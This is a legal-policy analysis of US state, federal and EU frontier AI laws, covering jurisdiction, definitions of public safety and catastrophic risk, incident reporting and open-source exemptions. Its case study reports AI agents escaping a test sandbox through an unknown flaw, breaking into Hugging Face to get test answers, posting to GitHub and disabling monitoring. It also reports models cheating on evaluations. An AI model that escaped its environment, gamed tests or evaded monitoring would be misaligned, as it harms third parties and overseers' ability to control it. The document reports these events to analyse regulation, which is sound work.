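The amended RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no territorial clause, and SB 315 mentions location mainly in its rules on disclosure statements. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major developer. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore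 calls the laws a de facto national standard.

New York's clause therefore excludes few released models. If a foreign company posts a frontier model's weights on a server in Singapore and someone in Buffalo runs them, the model is operating partly in New York. The clause may exclude a model that its developer trains in Texas and uses only there, although the law requires large developers to assess risks from internal use.

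A law can also be hard to enforce against a developer it covers. New York's Attorney General could sue a foreign developer that published no report, but collecting the penalty would be difficult if the company had no assets in the United States. The disclosure rules in New York and Illinois include a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. Neither law defines "large frontier model", but the term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since only those developers have to file. Someone reading the rules carelessly could apply the penalty to a local business that runs a foreign developer's model on its own computers.

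## Defining "public safety" and the harms a law targets

Compute and revenue determine which models and companies a frontier law covers. The law's description of harm determines what those companies must look for and report, and what they may keep secret. Frontier laws often use the phrase "public safety" in that description, but the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not define it.

### Where "public safety" appears

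California's SB 53 cites public safety as a reason both to report incidents to the government and to keep those reports from the public. In the text that AGORA reproduces, one finding is that incident reports are essential because they inform the authorities of risks to public safety. Another is that the same reports could threaten public safety if the public saw them. These findings are consistent, since state officials can read a report that the public can't, but a difficulty arises when the developer decides what to withhold.

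A developer that publishes a safety framework or a transparency report may redact whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act have the same clause. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a nerve agent. Publishing the test questions and the model's answers would be reckless, and a redaction clause should cover them. The public has a strong interest in knowing the result itself, but the developer could argue that publishing even that would attract people who want to misuse the model. This argument has some merit, but it is also very convenient for the developer because it gets stronger as the model gets more dangerous.

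New York's original act had slightly tighter wording. In the version that Counsel Stack reproduces, developers could redact for public safety only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks", so they needed an identifiable danger to justify a redaction. The March 2026 amendments dropped that condition.

Redactions do less damage if someone in government can see the full text. The state laws require a developer to explain its redactions and keep the redacted text for five years, but they don't require it to send that text to the state. This is true even of Illinois's compulsory audits. The auditor sees everything, but under the Illinois General Assembly text, the emergency management agency and the Attorney General are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

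The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. However, the U.S. House of Representatives text also entitles the department only to a redacted audit report, which developers have to publish. The two clauses conflict, and the drafters should say which one applies. A narrower redaction clause could read:

> A developer may withhold information on grounds of public safety only if publishing it would materially help someone cause a harm listed in section X. The developer must send the withheld text to the agency and must still publish the conclusion of each risk assessment.

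The phrase "public safety" can also make a law cover more models. In Representative Moran's draft, a significant risk to public safety is one of the grounds for designating a model. Read broadly, that ground could cover a model that drives a car badly or recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, though people don't usually consider either a frontier danger.

SB 53's whistleblower clause uses similar words more precisely. It protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk", a term the act defines. SB 315 has the same clause.

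Tying the clause to a defined term keeps ordinary workplace hazards out of it, but also makes it harder for employees to know when the law protects them. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that a danger to 49 people would not be enough. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate how much harm a new and uncertain risk might cause. It helps that they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but they still need some basis for expecting harm on that scale.

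### The meaning a court would supply

US courts generally give an undefined term its ordinary meaning. In *Perrin v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that "bribery" in a 1961 federal statute covered bribing a private company's employee, because the word's ordinary meaning when Congress passed the law was no longer limited to bribing public officials. State courts follow much the same rule for state laws.

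The ordinary meaning of "public safety" is broad, covering the work of police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews as well as protecting the public from danger in general. It includes road accidents but probably not purely financial losses. Courts also consider the surrounding words, and in the redaction clauses "public safety" appears next to trade secrets and national security, which suggests that it refers to sensitive information and not every possible hazard. SB 53 also tells courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Because one of those purposes is transparency, a court could use that instruction to limit redactions.

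The EU's Court of Justice takes a similar approach but gives purpose a more explicit role. In *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), it interpreted the word "parody", which an EU copyright directive used but did not define. The Court considered the word's everyday meaning, its context and the purposes of the rules containing it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk lists "safety" and "public security" separately, so a court would presumably give them different meanings. EU judges have generally applied "public security" to serious threats to a state, its institutions or its essential services, while "safety" could cover a defective product.

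These methods would eventually produce an answer, but a developer deciding what to publish next week can't wait for a court. Most frontier AI laws therefore define a more specific harm and base their main duties on it.

### Critical harm, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The definitions differ in how much harm they require and in whether they limit the ways it can happen.

| Term and law | Minimum scale | Kinds of harm | Closed list? |
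|---|---|---|---|
| Critical harm, SB 1047 | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crimes, comparable harms | No |
| Critical harm, original RAISE Act | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Weapons, autonomous crimes | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk, current state laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and certain crimes, evading control | Yes |
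| Catastrophic risk, FRONTIER Act | Same as the state laws | Same, plus help with cyber weapons | Yes |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | "Significant impact" on the EU market | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | No |
| Serious risk, Executive Order 14110 | No figure | Security, the national economy, "national public health or safety" | No |

SB 1047 listed harms from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, then added a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The bill didn't define "public safety and security", but the severity requirement would have limited the phrase, since a court would have asked whether a new kind of harm was about as bad as the listed ones. The bill also set no minimum number of victims for "mass casualties", so a developer who could estimate whether an accident might cost $500 million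 still couldn't tell whether 20 deaths would qualify.

Executive Order 14110 used "national public health or safety" in its model definition. The word "national" suggests that a local accident wouldn't count. The order set no threshold for deaths or losses, but it gave examples of dangerous tasks. The phrase resembles the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or national public health or safety. A court could judge the required scale of harm more easily from "debilitating" than from the order's word, "serious".

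Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which defines "systemic risk", is the broadest current definition. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the companies and products that use a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to any of the interests in the table. These include fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination or loss of privacy could qualify. But if a small, old model would discriminate against job applicants in the same way as a more capable one, the more capable model's developer could argue that the discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and so isn't a systemic risk.

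An open definition also needs some practical guidance. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models therefore names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, so the list gives developers a starting point without limiting what the law covers.

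### "Catastrophic risk", phrase by phrase

The US definition of catastrophic risk requires both harm on a certain scale and a particular kind of conduct by the model. Crowell & Moring's summary of SB 315 instead lists deaths, property damage and the model's conduct as alternatives. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its user's control would present a catastrophic risk even if it couldn't hurt anyone.

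#### "Foreseeable and material"

None of the laws specifies who must be able to foresee the risk, or how precisely. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer could have anticipated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their tools failed, and that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded them for it.

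Such evidence can show that misbehaviour was foreseeable, but the statutory definition requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition also excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated, which is awkward in a law about models whose abilities can appear without warning. A developer that did no testing might claim it foresaw nothing. A court should reject that defence because a reasonable developer would have tested, but the definition would be clearer if it covered risks that reasonable testing would reveal.

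"Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but it could refer to how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or both. A 1 in 100 chance of 60 deaths means 0.6 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths means 100. A developer that considered only probability might ignore the second risk. The FRONTIER Act directs developers and their assessors to weigh both probability and magnitude when deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Applying the same rule to "material" would be sensible.

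The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is unlikely to happen for ten years, so almost any catastrophic risk could count as imminent. The government's power to suspend a model depends on this term, and the word "imminent" is supposed to limit that power. Defining "imminent" by when the harm is likely to occur would restore the limit.

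#### "Materially contribute"

A developer's activities don't have to be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. Suppose a group of chemists can complete every step of making a poison except one, and a model solves that step for them. The model did little of the work, but its contribution was decisive and surely material. Only translating the chemists' shopping list would not be a material contribution. It is harder to say whether saving them three weeks of reading would be.

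New York's original act dealt more fully with harm that another person inflicts. It counted such harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. That test protects developers from blame for remote events. It suits a law that penalises harm better than one that requires a risk assessment, since a developer should assess some dangers before knowing whether any precaution would work.

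The definition covers the "storage" of a model as well as its use. If thieves copy poorly protected weights and use them in an attack, the developer's storage of the model may have materially contributed to the harm, even though the developer never released the model.

#### "A single incident"

The thresholds apply to one incident at a time. In LawAI's example, a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times might not count. Property damage raises the same problem. If agents attack 400 hospitals and each hospital loses $3 million, the losses total $1.2 billion. A court would probably treat attacks by the same agents over one weekend as a single incident. But if different users caused the losses over a year by exploiting the same fault in the model, the court might count 400 incidents, each far below the threshold.

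Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 30 serious injuries would meet the threshold. But the wording doesn't allow casualties and property damage to be combined, so an event that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property falls below both thresholds.

A limited aggregation rule would help:

> "Incident" includes a series of events that result from substantially the same capability, defect or failure of safeguards and occur within 12 months.

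This would cover the hospitals. It would also make forecasting harder, because a developer would have to estimate the combined effect of many people using its model.

#### The conduct that counts

A harm qualifies under the state laws only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, or evades control. Arson is not on the list, so if an autonomous system set fire to $2 billion of unoccupied warehouses, the event might not qualify unless the system had also evaded control. The original RAISE Act would have covered the fire because it included any crime in New York's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

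LawAI points out that a cyberattack, murder or theft also falls outside the definition if a person directs the model to commit it, no matter how large the scale. For an autonomous agent, it will be hard to decide what counts as "meaningful" oversight. A person who approves 5,000 actions an hour by clicking a button is formally supervising the agent but can't be reading what it does.

#### Public information and expert help

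All these laws exclude risks from information that people can already find in public "in a substantially similar form", as long as the source isn't itself a foundation model. A developer therefore doesn't have to treat its model as a weapons risk just because the model can repeat what is in a library book. The phrase "substantially similar form" matters because a model can combine public facts from 40 papers into a working procedure that may not itself be public.

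The exception's reference to other sources leaves a loophole. Someone could post a model's dangerous answer on a website, and the developer could then argue that the website is a public source. Excluding copies of AI output would close this loophole.

The state laws set a standard of quality for help with weapons ("expert-level assistance"), while the FRONTIER Act sets a standard of scarcity ("assistance that is not publicly available"). The table shows whether four kinds of help would qualify under each standard if the resulting harm were large enough.

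| What the model provides | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon recipe that is already in public libraries | Outside | Outside |
| An expert diagnosis of why someone's weapon experiment failed | Inside | Inside |
| Simple coaching for a beginner that is available nowhere else | Probably outside | Inside |
| Code for a cyberattack that a person then launches | Outside | Inside if the code is a "cyber weapon" |

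The best argument for the federal wording is that someone with no training could need coaching that a professional chemist might find elementary. However, "expert-level" is easier to test, because evaluators can compare a model's answers with those of specialists. It is much harder to prove that help is not publicly available anywhere.

The federal wording also has an unintended loophole. If anyone can use a chatbot for free, the chatbot's help is arguably "publicly available". A court probably wouldn't let a developer escape the definition by releasing its own model, but the developer could point to a competitor's model that gives the same help. The separate exception for public information avoids this argument by excluding foundation models as sources. The weapons clause should do the same:

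> Assistance that a person without specialist training could not readily obtain from a source other than a foundation model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

AI laws define "catastrophic risk" to identify the harms developers should prevent and "critical safety incident" to identify the events they should report. The break-in at Hugging Face is a test case for the incident definitions.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity turned off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents found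 an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

#### Under the state definitions

Only California's law was in force, but SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same terms. We assume that the agents were running on frontier models.

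OpenAI had lost control of them in any ordinary sense. Under the state laws, however, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The same condition applies to unauthorised access to a model's weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the known losses were far below $1 billion.

The remaining clause, on deception, applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the episode shows that the risk of a catastrophe is materially higher. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in clearly meets all these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The evidence available in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

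The clause also excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion as covering that kind of safety test. A developer can't avoid reporting an incident merely because it began during an evaluation.

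Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and far short of a mass-casualty event. The case that the incident met this condition became stronger in August. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as describing the agents' autonomous hacking as "a critical shift in the security landscape". Having drawn that conclusion, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. But even if everyone agreed that the risk had increased, OpenAI could still have no duty to report the incident if the deception condition was not met.

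A reporting duty with so many conditions defeats much of its purpose. The government wants a report to find out whether agents deceived their developer and how dangerous they are, but the developer must answer those questions itself before it has to report. After the break-in, states had to ask for information in other ways. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers.

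#### Under broader definitions

The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement covers "loss of control of such model", with no condition about injury. The break-in would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report once it had enough information to reasonably believe it had lost control. If it discovered the escape before linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, as it might have, the deadline would have run from that discovery.

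New York also had a broad definition before the March 2026 amendments. A "safety incident" included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The break-in would fit either description. The incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so OpenAI could have argued about the size of the risk, but not about deception or physical injury.

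Other events show the same difference between the laws. KQED reports that OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. According to the California complaint described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

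| Event | Current state definitions | FRONTIER Act | Original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Arguable | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Escape followed by a GitHub post | Arguable | Probably | Arguable |
| Agents disable monitoring | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| Thieves copy weights but hurt nobody | No | Yes | Probably |

The state definitions fail most clearly in the case of stolen weights. Once criminals or a foreign government have copies, the developer may never get them back. If a state requires a report only after someone has died, it has no chance to help prevent the harm.

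The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, even if no one is injured. Whether the break-in met that definition could therefore depend on whether the agents reached people's personal data.

#### How little control must a developer lose?

Dropping the injury condition could bring in too much, because none of the laws defines "loss of control". A coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes the wrong file is briefly outside its user's control. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted, developers might send thousands of reports, and officials could overlook the important ones. A definition could describe the loss of control instead of waiting for an injury:

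> "Loss of control" means that a frontier model, without its developer's authorisation, (a) gains access to a computer system outside the environment assigned to it; (b) disables or evades monitoring; or (c) continues to operate after the developer has tried to stop it.

All three OpenAI incidents would probably qualify, but the deleted file would not. For minor cases under (b), such as an agent that closes a log file by mistake, the law could allow a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reporting for many incidents that don't need an urgent response. An agency could adjust which events go in each group through rulemaking.

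### Closed lists and open clauses

With a closed list, developers know which dangers to test for, and a court can't penalize them for a kind of harm that isn't on it. But the list has to be complete on the day the legislature votes. Drafters can easily leave out even a familiar crime, as the arson example shows, and a new danger may not resemble any existing crime.

SB 1047's catch-all and the EU's reference to "society as a whole" avoid that problem, but companies can interpret such open wording differently. One company might read the EU phrase to include election manipulation, damage to children's education and mass unemployment, while another considers only physical disasters. Both could write lengthy risk assessments that cover different risks. Open wording also gives officials more room to pursue a company for political reasons.

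A legislature can define harms differently for different duties. Arnold and Llerena argue that light reporting duties can cover a wider range of harms than more onerous disclosure duties. A duty to report incidents could cover any event comparable in severity to those on a list, but a large fine for failing to prevent a harm should apply only to listed harms. A legislature might accept a catch-all like SB 1047's for a power to suspend a model, provided that the agency must explain how the harm compares with the listed ones and a court can review that comparison quickly.

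Another objection to catastrophic-risk definitions is that they deliberately exclude some harms that affect many people. A recruitment model could unfairly reject 200,000 people over several years without killing anyone or destroying any property. A model could expose intimate details about millions of users. A medical chatbot could contribute to two deaths a month in different cities, or 120 over five years, with no single incident involving more than a few people. Most people may be more likely to suffer harms like these than an attack with a biological weapon, and a law that calls only the attack a "catastrophe" may direct the best-funded companies' attention away from the other harms.

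Defenders of the narrow definitions reply that other laws deal with those harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025) contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are considering rules on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Such laws can apply to the employer or clinic that uses a model, regardless of whether the model took 10^26 operations to train. A framework for securing model weights would do little for someone a hiring tool had unfairly rejected.

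The frontier laws SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act all state that their duties add to those under other laws. SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk did not stop California from suing OpenAI in November over public nuisance, a much older and more open-ended concept. According to Boone, the state also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and wants a court to order changes to its practices and make it give up profits. The company replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

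The reply is strongest for discrimination and privacy, where legislatures already have separate rules and people know roughly what they are trying to prevent. It is weaker for the medical chatbot. A person harmed by bad advice may be able to sue, but each lawsuit concerns one patient, and perhaps only the developer has enough records to see that the same fault contributed to all 120 deaths. Without redefining catastrophe, a frontier law could require developers to report when they learn that a single defect has contributed to repeated deaths or serious injuries. This duty would need a lower threshold than the 12-month aggregation rule, which would not cover 24 deaths a year.

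## Defining "open source"

Once legislators have settled which models, developers and harms a bill covers, they are often asked to exempt open-source AI. The EU granted a partial exemption, while the US state laws on frontier models have none. Any exemption depends on the meaning of "open source", which is well established for software but not for AI models.

### Why the software meaning doesn't carry over

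Programmers write software as source code, which another program usually turns into a file that a computer can run. If they publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, other programmers can fix or improve the program. The runnable file alone is much less useful to them, because hardly anyone can edit it directly.

An AI model's weights resemble source code because anyone who has them can change the model's behaviour by training it further, without seeing the original data. But they also resemble a compiled program, because nobody can read through a trillion numbers to find the ones that cause bad tax advice, or reliably tell from them which books the model learned from. The non-profit Open Source Initiative explains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that modifying an AI system takes more than source code, so AI needs its own definition of open source.

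A developer decides separately whether to publish a model's weights, training code and training data, and the licence controls what people may do with whatever is published. When the weights are public, the code, data and licence can each be open or closed, which gives eight combinations.

Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, is a mixed case. Its weights are public under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about the training data. A law firm could adapt the model to draft contracts without asking permission, but a newspaper could not find out from the release whether Mistral had trained the model on its articles. Mistral (2025) nevertheless placed the model among "open-source models" in its announcement.

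### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative text, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People can exercise those freedoms fully only if they have the form of the system that is best for making changes, so the developer must provide:

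- **Data information:** a complete description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee.
- **Code:** the full source code used to process the data and to train and run the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings that training produced.

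The licence may require people to release modified versions under the same terms. The definition applies to parts of a system as well as the whole, so a company can't call a model's weights open source unless it also publishes the related code and information about the training data.

Few well-known commercial models qualify. In a 2025 presentation, the OSPO Alliance, a European open-source group, gives OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, as examples of open-source AI. It says that Llama, Mixtral, Granite and many other commercial models don't comply.

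#### The dispute over training data

The most disputed part of the definition requires a developer to describe all of its training data but not to publish data it can't legally share. Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patient records that privacy law prevents it from releasing. If the definition required the data itself, the model could never be open source. Under the current rule, it could qualify if the hospital described the records in enough detail and published everything else.

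Critics object that a description is a poor substitute for the data. Outsiders can't check whether it is complete, so a developer could leave out a collection of pirated books. The description must let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system, but the definition doesn't specify how similar the two systems must be. Testing whether they are equivalent would also be expensive. At the illustrative price of $2 per 10^18 operations, repeating a training run of 10^25 operations would cost $20 million.

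The Open Source Initiative replies that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. An article published by All Things Open adds that detailed information about the data makes a system reproducible without breaking the law, and compares this approach to the GNU General Public License, which defines source code as the preferred form for making modifications. This is a good answer for someone who wants to modify a model, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to study one, since a researcher investigating why a model misdiagnoses older patients would need to look at the records it was trained on.

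The rule still requires more than many supposedly open-source models provide, according to Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla (ADMIN Magazine, *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*, 2024).

A legislature can settle this dispute differently for different purposes. An exemption meant to help outsiders investigate bias or copyright infringement should require access to the training data wherever that is lawful. If the aim is to help small companies build products, permission to use and adapt the weights matters much more than access to the data.

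### The EU exemption

The EU AI Act has separate exemptions for open-source systems and open-source models. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties under Article 50. An open-source program for sorting holiday photos would therefore be exempt, but one for ranking job applicants would still be covered because it is high-risk.

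Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of their duties, and Article 54(6) adds an exemption for providers based outside the EU. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that meets these conditions qualifies for the exemptions if it is below the systemic-risk tier.

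| Duty | Does it apply to the open model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Recital 102 of the Act gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can help research, innovation and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and usage information provides a high level of transparency. But an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright, so the last two duties in the table still apply.

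Dropping the requirement to appoint a representative is harder to justify on grounds of transparency, because public weights don't give regulators someone inside the EU to contact. The exemption saves a small foreign project the cost of hiring a representative, but makes the remaining copyright duties harder to enforce against it.

#### Licence terms

If a licence leaves out any of the four rights, the model doesn't qualify. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying. The provider can verify users' identities for safety or security, but can't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. People must also be free to modify the model and pass it on, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the original developer.

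The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a restriction that starts above a certain number of users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The guidelines seem to contradict themselves on other restrictions. One paragraph allows no limits on use except those that ensure attribution or keep the model under similar terms. A later paragraph also accepts safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

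The later paragraph is more specific, so a provider can probably rely on it. A ban on using a model to design pathogens should pass the test because it addresses a serious danger and applies to everyone. A ban on all medical uses is more doubtful because it would stop a clinic from using the model to translate appointment letters. The test depends partly on "public safety", which the guidelines don't define.

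#### Payment and published information

Under Recital 103, the provider must also not require payment for access, use, modification or distribution. The European Commission interprets payment broadly. A provider breaks this condition if academics can use its model for free but companies must pay, or if users have to buy support before the model will work. It also does so if it offers the model only on its own website and makes money from advertisements there. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data solely for the model's security and gains nothing from it commercially. A provider that requires an email address before a download and later sends marketing to it could lose the exemption.

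A company can offer optional paid services, including a premium version with more features. It can publish a model's weights and also sell access to the model on its own servers, as long as the free version remains fully usable. The Commission ignores payments between microenterprises, which under EU rules generally have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover.

The information about use must at least cover the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, as well as the technical means needed to build it into a product. The exemption doesn't require the provider to publish training code or a full description of the data, which is the main difference from the Open Source Initiative's test.

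| Question | EU exemption | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Must the weights be public? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the training code be public? | No | Yes |
| What must the developer disclose about data? | A summary, under a separate duty | A complete description |
| Can the licence forbid dangerous uses? | Yes, if the limits are proportionate | No |
| Can the developer charge for a copy? | No | The text has no rule on price |

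Neither test is stricter than the other in every case. Mistral Large 3 meets the EU's licence condition but fails the Open Source Initiative's definition because it lacks data information. A fully documented model whose developer charged €10 per download could meet the Initiative's definition but fail the EU's condition.

#### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models in the systemic-risk tier. Lenhart and colleagues observe that the Act treats open and proprietary models in that tier the same.

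Publishing a model can partly replace documentation, but not the testing and risk reduction that this tier requires. A public description of a model's architecture doesn't reveal whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Outside researchers might find out by testing the published weights, but by then anyone else could be using them.

The cut-off also means that the Act gives only developers of smaller models an incentive to release them under a free licence.

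### How US laws and bills treat released weights

#### "Widely available" weights

Executive Order 14110 avoided the term "open source" and referred to models with "widely available" weights, such as those posted publicly on the internet. It recognised that publishing weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, including the removal of safeguards. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult on the subject and report back. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restricting such weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended monitoring the risks.

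The phrase suits a law about danger because it describes who can get the weights, regardless of what the licence allows. It would cover leaked models such as Meta's first Llama, whose weights spread online in 2023 after Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. The point at which availability becomes "wide" is less clear. If a developer gives the weights to 3,000 approved researchers and none of them leaks a copy, a court could reasonably decide either way.

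#### SB 1047

Open-source developers worried that California's SB 1047 would make them responsible for copies they couldn't control. The June 2024 version, as described by the California State Assembly, partly addressed this concern. It required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but this covered derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if the developer controlled them. The Assembly committee assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded wouldn't contain a permanent kill switch. The bill also reserved one of five seats on a new oversight board for a member of that community.

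Other duties were still difficult for open developers. The bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative could cause critical harm. Derivatives included copies whose safeguards other people had removed, so a developer of an open-weight model would have had to consider what others might do to it. Though demanding, this was the most realistic way to assess a model that anyone could modify.

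The annual certification suited open models less well, because a developer had to keep submitting it for as long as the covered model remained available for public use. Others could keep sharing an open-weight model for decades after the developer withdrew it, so the duty might never have ended. A drafter could avoid this by ending the duty a fixed number of years after the developer stops distributing the model.

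#### Open release as deployment

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) does not exempt open models. Its definition of "deploy" covers any release, sale or access outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". To deploy a system, a developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request.

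The bill doesn't define "open-source", but this does little harm. A developer that published weights under a restrictive licence would still be providing access outside its custody, so it would gain nothing by arguing that the release wasn't open source. A law needs a precise definition of "open source" mainly when the term exempts someone from a duty.

The penalty of at least $1 million for each day of a violation is harder to apply to an open release than to a hosted service, which the developer can switch off. If a developer publishes weights without joining the programme and removes them a week later, after 50,000 people have downloaded them, the bill doesn't make clear whether the violation ended with the removal or continues while people use the copies. A drafter could set a fixed penalty for the release and a daily one for as long as the developer offers the download.

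#### Release as a substantial modification

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has no open-source exemption in its definitions. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers downloadable models as well as hosted services. The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which can require a new disclosure even if the model was already on sale.

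This is sensible because using a model through a company's servers and having its weights carry different risks. A company that hosts a model can block suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't do either for copies that others have downloaded. Developers also often offer hosted access and publish the weights at different times. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mistral offered a preview through its servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. If the model were above the bill's compute threshold, the second release could require a new disclosure 23 days after the first.

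The definition's final words weaken the rule by limiting it to a significant change "that necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that its model is harmless, so publishing the weights doesn't necessitate an assessment and isn't a substantial modification. But the assessment is supposed to establish whether the model is harmless. The bill should treat every first release of a frontier model's weights as a substantial modification.

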